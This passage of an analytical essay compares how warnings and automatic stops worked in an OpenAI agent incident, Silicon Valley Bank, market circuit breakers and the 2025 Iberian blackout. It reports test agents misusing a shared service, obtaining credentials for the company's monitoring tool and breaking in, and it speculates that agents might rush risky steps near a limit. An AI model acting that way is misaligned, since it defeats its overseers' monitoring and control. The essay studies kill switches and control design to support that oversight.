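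Hindsight can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring methods during the investigation to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. A fair test would use behaviour the designers had not seen. The alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

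### The price of stopping for every signal

Stopping a system is expensive, so people who let one run are not always careless. After the incident, OpenAI paused some training of its newest models, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company called the cost and the research delay significant.

Suppose a laboratory runs one test around the clock for 30 days, or 720 hours. It receives 100 serious alerts at different times, and each takes six hours to investigate fully. If the laboratory paused the test during every investigation, it would lose 600 hours and have only 120 left for testing. If it never paused the test, it would eventually let a real attack continue.

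OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts is a compromise in which responders have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. Suppose responders in the example can dismiss 80 of the 100 alerts in that time. The other 20 would each pause the test for the remaining five and a half hours of the investigation, so the laboratory would lose 110 hours, or about 15 per cent of the month. It could lose less time by pausing only the agents involved.

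The new rule requires whoever wants a run to continue to justify that decision. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, it would have continued only if somebody had shown that the alert was false. Nobody could have done so, because the responders had traced the alert to real activity. This assumes that OpenAI would have classed the alert as severe, and the company was still defining its severity levels in August.

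Bank supervisors could use a similar default. For example, the law could stop a bank from growing if an urgent finding stayed open for six months, unless a named official signed an exemption. Two of the liquidity findings at Silicon Valley Bank were urgent, so the limit would have applied from May 2022, ten months before the run. It would have given managers a strong reason to fix the bank's liquidity problems, though it might not have saved the bank, because the fastest growth was already over. Supervisors might become reluctant to call a finding urgent, so somebody would have to check how they used the label.

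### A long slow phase and a short fast one

The Fed describes the failure of Silicon Valley Bank as a long build-up of weakness followed by a disorderly collapse. The OpenAI incident followed a similar pattern. Whether reviewers had enough time therefore depends on the stage. They had weeks or years while the weakness was building up, and hours or days once it turned into a crisis.

During a fast phase, delay lets the damage multiply, as in the overnight example. During a slow phase, the damage may hardly grow, but each day brings another chance for the fast phase to begin, so a weakness that has done no harm for a month can still be urgent. Suppose that chance is 2 per cent a day, an invented figure. The chance that a fix will come too late is then 4 per cent if staff take two days, 25 per cent if they take 14 days (the time between OpenAI's June alert and the break-in), and 61 per cent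 if they take 46 days (the time since the May sighting).

Authority and incentives are the right remedies for the slow phase. Staff need to know whom to tell about an odd event, and that person needs a deadline and the power to stop the system. A regulator also needs penalties large enough that ignoring it costs a company more than complying. Review before a restart can also help. Before resuming the tests on 7 July, OpenAI could have asked every team whether it had seen agents misuse the shared service, which might have brought the May sighting to the security leaders' attention.

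During the fast phase, only measures prepared in advance are likely to work in time. For AI agents, that means isolated test environments and automatic pauses. OpenAI is working on a system that would end a test if the staff it alerts do not respond quickly. For a bank, it means emergency funding that is ready to use. In 2022, Silicon Valley Bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Fed's emergency lending facility, and it lacked the necessary arrangements when the run began. According to the Fed, better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

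Nobody in the slow phase knows when it will end, so the deadline for dealing with a warning should depend on how much harm the fast phase could do, even if the weakness has caused no trouble so far. A fault that could at worst spoil one test can wait for the weekly meeting, but one that lets agents reach other companies' systems should stop the test the same day.

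## Whether automatic stops contain cascades or deepen them

The third dispute is about automatic stops, the main tool for handling a failure's fast phase. Stock exchanges and power grids have used them for decades, with mixed results. A stop gives people time to respond if the connected systems can wait, but it spreads the failure if those systems depend on what was switched off.

### The rush before a halt

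An approaching halt can also speed up a fall in prices. Traders who expect a halt will try to sell before it starts, and their sales push the price towards the limit that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect.

An early draft of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes the best-known example, which comes from China. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after steep falls in share prices the year before. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 major companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall would close the market for the day. Prices hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, reaching the second limit seven minutes after trading resumed. They hit both again on 7 January, when the session lasted 30 minutes, including the halt. The authorities suspended the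 rule the same day.

The limits were only 2 percentage points apart, so anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to fear the second. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the halts failed to calm the market, delayed the discovery of fair prices and added to volatility. But some of the selling would have happened without the rule, and two days of trading are too little data to estimate how much.

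On 27 October 1997, a 4.54 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index halted trading on American exchanges for 30 minutes, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). Within 24 minutes of the restart, prices reached the second limit, which closed the market early. The industry concluded that the limits were too low, and that their closeness and the threat of early closure may have added to the selling. It has changed the first limit from about 12 per cent in 1988 to 5.4 per cent in early 1997, 10 per cent in 1998 and 7 per cent under the present rules.

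### A model of the magnet effect

The published version of the paper, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), explains how a halt could have this effect even if nobody panics. The model has two kinds of investor, who disagree about what shares will be worth. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. While the market is open, they can keep their debts safe by selling some shares whenever the price falls. The threat of closure changes this:

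1. Once the market closes, optimists cannot sell, and a further fall could leave them unable to repay. They therefore refuse to hold borrowed shares when it closes.
2. The pessimists have to buy what the optimists sell, so the price drops to what pessimists think the shares are worth.
3. Optimists foresee this drop and start selling before the price reaches the limit.
4. Their sales lower the price and make it more volatile, which brings the limit closer.

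In the 2017 draft's example, a 5 per cent fall closes the market for the rest of the day. Pessimists own 10 per cent of the wealth and value shares 2 per cent lower than optimists do. Daily volatility never exceeds about 3.2 per cent without a circuit breaker, but with one it reaches 6 per cent near the limit if a quarter of the day has passed, and 4.5 per cent if three-quarters has passed. It is higher earlier in the day because a closure then would trap investors for longer. The distortion is greater when pessimists own little of the market, because the price then has further to fall to reach their valuation.

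The circuit breaker does prevent some extremes. In a second version of the example, where the amount of disagreement varies, prices range over more than 6 per cent on fewer days, but over 4.5 to 6 per cent on more days. The published paper finds that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall. The model also implies that a regulator who sets a limit using prices from before the rule existed will underestimate how often the market will hit it.

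Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how researchers tested the model on E-mini futures trading between 2013 and 2020. As prices approached the limit, volatility rose at an increasing rate, large falls became more likely and trading grew heavier. This fits the model, but prices approach the limit only when they are falling, so it is hard to separate fear of the halt from fear of whatever caused the fall. The example also assumes a closure for the rest of the day, which is much more frightening than a 15-minute pause.

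### More than a thousand halts in a morning

Stops on individual securities can cause a different problem. On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after a worldwide sell-off, and the limit up–limit down system introduced after the Flash Crash produced 1,278 trading halts. A preliminary SEC study found that opening procedures and trading rules had made the volatility worse, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

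Many of the halts affected exchange-traded products, such as funds whose shares trade on an exchange. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They cannot do this safely if the fund or some of its holdings have stopped trading. Although each halt protected one security from a bad price, it also removed a price that traders needed to value others. Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs* quotes the SEC's chair as saying that some exchange-traded products appeared to trade at sharp discounts to the value of their assets.

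The trigger was also faulty. The system measures price moves from a reference price, which normally comes from the opening auction. If a security had no opening trade, the exchanges used the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell, which could be far from a fair price early on a chaotic morning. The exchanges found that most halts occurred in securities without an opening trade, according to their analysis cited in a document published by the SEC. They corrected the method in July 2016. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) adds that exchanges had made matters worse by responding at different times and in different ways.

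### Four halts in March 2020

The halts of March 2020 are the best evidence for market-wide stops. As the pandemic spread, the S&P 500 index fell 7 per cent below its previous close on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time.

| Date | Halt began (a.m. unless stated) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
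| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt ending. Quoted prices soon became about as steady as on other days of that turbulent spring. The group found no magnet effect at 7 or 13 per cent. Prices fell further after every halt but never reached the second limit, and on 11 March they fell just over 6 per cent before rising again.

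The group consisted of the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was judging its members' own rules. Its evidence against a magnet effect is also weak. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after only one second, which left hardly any time for a rush to build in ordinary trading.

The academic evidence is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023) found that volatility and trading costs rose immediately after the market reopened. But the halts also increased trading and encouraged people to buy the shares that had fallen most, so Li and Yao judged them stabilising overall. Another study, summarised in an event notice from John Lothian News, found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. A later paper, *Breaking news* (Winkelmann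 and Yao, 2026), found that futures prices tended to overshoot around circuit breakers, because a halt prevents traders from pricing news as it arrives. Hui Chen, who co-wrote the magnet-effect model, sees no obvious sign that the market was malfunctioning in March 2020 and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

These disagreements persist because nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without its halt. A market-wide halt stops every American share at once, so no similar shares go on trading for comparison. Li and Yao used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in another group, but its reliability depends on how well the groups match. Markets also tend to calm down after their most volatile moments, with or without a halt. There are few cases to study, since the index had fallen 7 per cent during a day only 16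 times between 1962 and the group's report. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) still call circuit breakers "ill-understood and understudied". They see circuit breakers as a tool against runs, in which people sell mainly because they expect others to sell.

### The Iberian blackout

Stops can do more damage in an electricity grid, because a grid must balance supply and demand continuously. Power stations have protective devices that disconnect them when the voltage is high enough to damage equipment. On 28 April 2025, such disconnections helped black out mainland Spain and Portugal. The times below come from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, except the last, which is from T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*.

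| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators supplying 355 megawatts drop out in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts drop out in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts drop out across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:23 | The direct-current lines to France disconnect, and the Iberian system collapses |

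The first three losses came to about 2,000 megawatts, only 8 per cent of the load that Spain eventually lost, according to figures from Digital Substation. They were enough to start a cascade because each disconnection raised the voltage, which made the next disconnection more likely. Many generators had been helping to keep the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, a part of the electrical flow that affects voltage, and that help ended when they disconnected. Power lines also carried less electricity, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up further.

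A simplified example shows how protection that is sensible for each plant can disconnect all of them. Suppose five plants disconnect at 436, 438, 440, 442 and 444 kilovolts, and each loss raises the voltage by 2.5 kilovolts. If the voltage reaches 436, the first plant disconnects and the voltage rises to 438.5, which disconnects the second plant, and the remaining three follow. If all five could tolerate anything below 442, none would disconnect at 436. But a surge to 442 would then disconnect all five at once, and each owner would run a greater risk of damage for the benefit of everyone else.

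Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, so the highest permitted voltage was close to the level at which plants disconnected. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings did not follow the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. Rooftop solar systems also disconnected, and Power Magazine reports that grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of them. High voltage had often disconnected generators and customers before, which EPRI, an electricity research institute, considers a symptom of a systemic problem.

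Load shedding, a second kind of automatic stop, then operated but did not contain the failure. When supply falls short, the grid's frequency drops, and load shedding disconnects some customers to restore the balance. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, reported that load shedding had worked correctly on the transmission network. But high voltage had caused the failure, and load shedding could not stop it. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines.

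Still, some of the evidence from the blackout favours automation. Operators had to connect shunt reactors, devices that lower the voltage, by hand. About 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12.32, and there was no time to connect the rest. According to T&D World, automatic disconnections at the edge of the failure kept the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe. They separated the failing grid from a healthy one, while disconnections inside the region removed support that other plants needed.

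### Four conditions, applied to AI agents

These cases suggest that a stop needs a trigger that measures the failure, a safe state to pause in, coordination with linked systems and a plan for restarting. AI agents only partly meet these conditions.

An automatic stop can fail if its trigger measures the wrong thing. Load shedding responded to frequency when the trouble was voltage, and the 2015 trading halts relied on distorted reference prices. Chen recommends looking for direct signs of disorder as well as a fall in price. A company can easily count an agent's payments, messages or deleted files, but it has more trouble counting answers that are plausible but wrong. A stop may therefore catch an agent that sends too many refunds but miss one that gives bad medical advice. The trigger must also be out of the agents' reach. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring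 tool, whereas exchanges use an index that an outside firm calculates every second.

Traders can usually wait 15 minutes for a market to reopen. A refund agent can also wait, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and a hospital may need the next answer immediately. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Suppose three AI providers handle 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the traffic, and each has spare capacity equal to a fifth of its usual load. If the largest shuts down and all its customers switch to the other two, those two will receive an extra 50 per cent of the total traffic but have room for only 10 per cent. Unless they turn customers away, they may fail too, much as the Spanish generators did. Companies should decide in advance which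 work can wait and which needs a person or a simpler program to take over.

Coordination is difficult even for well-organised markets. After the 1987 crash, the official inquiry recognised that trading in shares and futures would have to stop together, but the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that this was hard to arrange. Stock markets had no limits, while futures exchanges had long used price limits, which kept prices from moving past a set level but did not halt trading for a set time. In 2020, the Chicago exchange still stopped its futures by hand after hearing of each stock market halt on a conference call, and was about a minute late. During those delays, traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts. AI agents could do far more in a minute, and their owners may not know whom to call. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that a shutdown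 can act on anything from a single chip or network address to a whole data centre, and that different organisations may control each switch. Someone must find the source of the incident, choose the least disruptive switch that will end it, reach whoever controls that switch and check that it worked. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) adds that it is still unclear who should give the order and when it would be justified.

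Restarting can be harder than stopping. American exchanges reopen with auctions, and since October 2020 the related futures have resumed five minutes before shares to help traders judge prices. Spain took 16 hours to restore power, and Power Peak Digest reports that the first attempts to restart power stations without outside electricity (a "black start") failed. With AI agents, the danger is that restarting the system also restarts whatever caused the failure. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after the company resumed their tests in July. A safer plan would clear shared messages and memories first, then restart a few agents and watch them before adding more.

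Agents might also produce a magnet effect. Trading agents could sell ahead of a halt as people do, perhaps faster. An agent that earns rewards for finishing tasks might rush through risky steps as it nears a limit, though this is speculation. A company can reduce the risk by not telling its agents how close they are to a limit, but an exchange can't hide its limits as easily because fair trading depends on everyone knowing the rules.

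### What a kill switch leaves running

*Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* (Smith, November 2026) rejected the kill switch in favour of containment. The main reason to agree is that stopping an agent may not undo what it has already set going, such as orders it has placed, passwords it has changed or instructions it has given to someone else's agents.

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agents send out 50 wrong orders before a kill switch stops them. Suppliers' agents accept these orders and place orders of their own. If each wrong order causes 0.5 more on average, the eventual total is 50 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 100. If each causes 0.9 more, the total is 500. If each causes more than one, the number can keep growing even though the switch stopped the manufacturer's agents as intended.

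The example also shows why an early stop is still useful. If the switch had acted after 5 orders instead of 50, the totals would have been 10 and 50. The manufacturer could reduce them further by holding orders briefly before sending them, as the retailer does with refunds, and by sending cancellations as soon as the switch acts. Cancellations help only if suppliers' systems process them as quickly as orders. Containment also has a weakness, because it depends on someone knowing beforehand which connections an agent could misuse.

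Bill Gates made a broader objection in September, telling NBC that "it's not enough to have a kill switch", as Slashdot's *Bill Gates Says an AI 'Kill Switch' Isn't Enough* (2026) reports. His more immediate worry was people who use AI for cyberattacks or bioterrorism. A provider can cut such people off if it notices them, but a criminal who runs a model on private computers will not install a switch for the authorities. These objections show that a kill switch is not a complete defence, but they do not show that a company should run fast agents without one.

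### Trials and drills

Unlike market researchers, AI researchers can compare the same failure with and without a stop, by planting the same fault many times in a simulated network of companies. One set of trials would have no stop, another would let each company stop its own agents, and a third would coordinate the stops. A fourth would tell the agents where the limit was, to test for a magnet effect. Researchers should count the harm to every company, including harm that occurs after the stop and harm caused by the interruption itself. If large cascades occur in 20 per cent of runs without a stop and 10 per cent with one, about 200 runs of each kind would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

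A simulation omits connections that its designers don't know about, so companies also need live drills. American exchanges run industry tests of their market-wide halts four times a year. While preparing for one in 2019, they discovered that their plans for reopening the day after a full closure differed, and they agreed on a common procedure.

An AI provider could do something similar by switching off one model for 15 minutes at a quiet time, first for a few willing customers and later for many. Each customer would record which services failed, where its work went and how long recovery took. The drill should exclude services whose failure could endanger patients or the public, and their operators would have to rely on simulations and rehearsed fallbacks. If services that never used the model began to fail, the provider would know that shutting it off could spread a failure, and it could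 add capacity or stagger the shutdown before the next drill.
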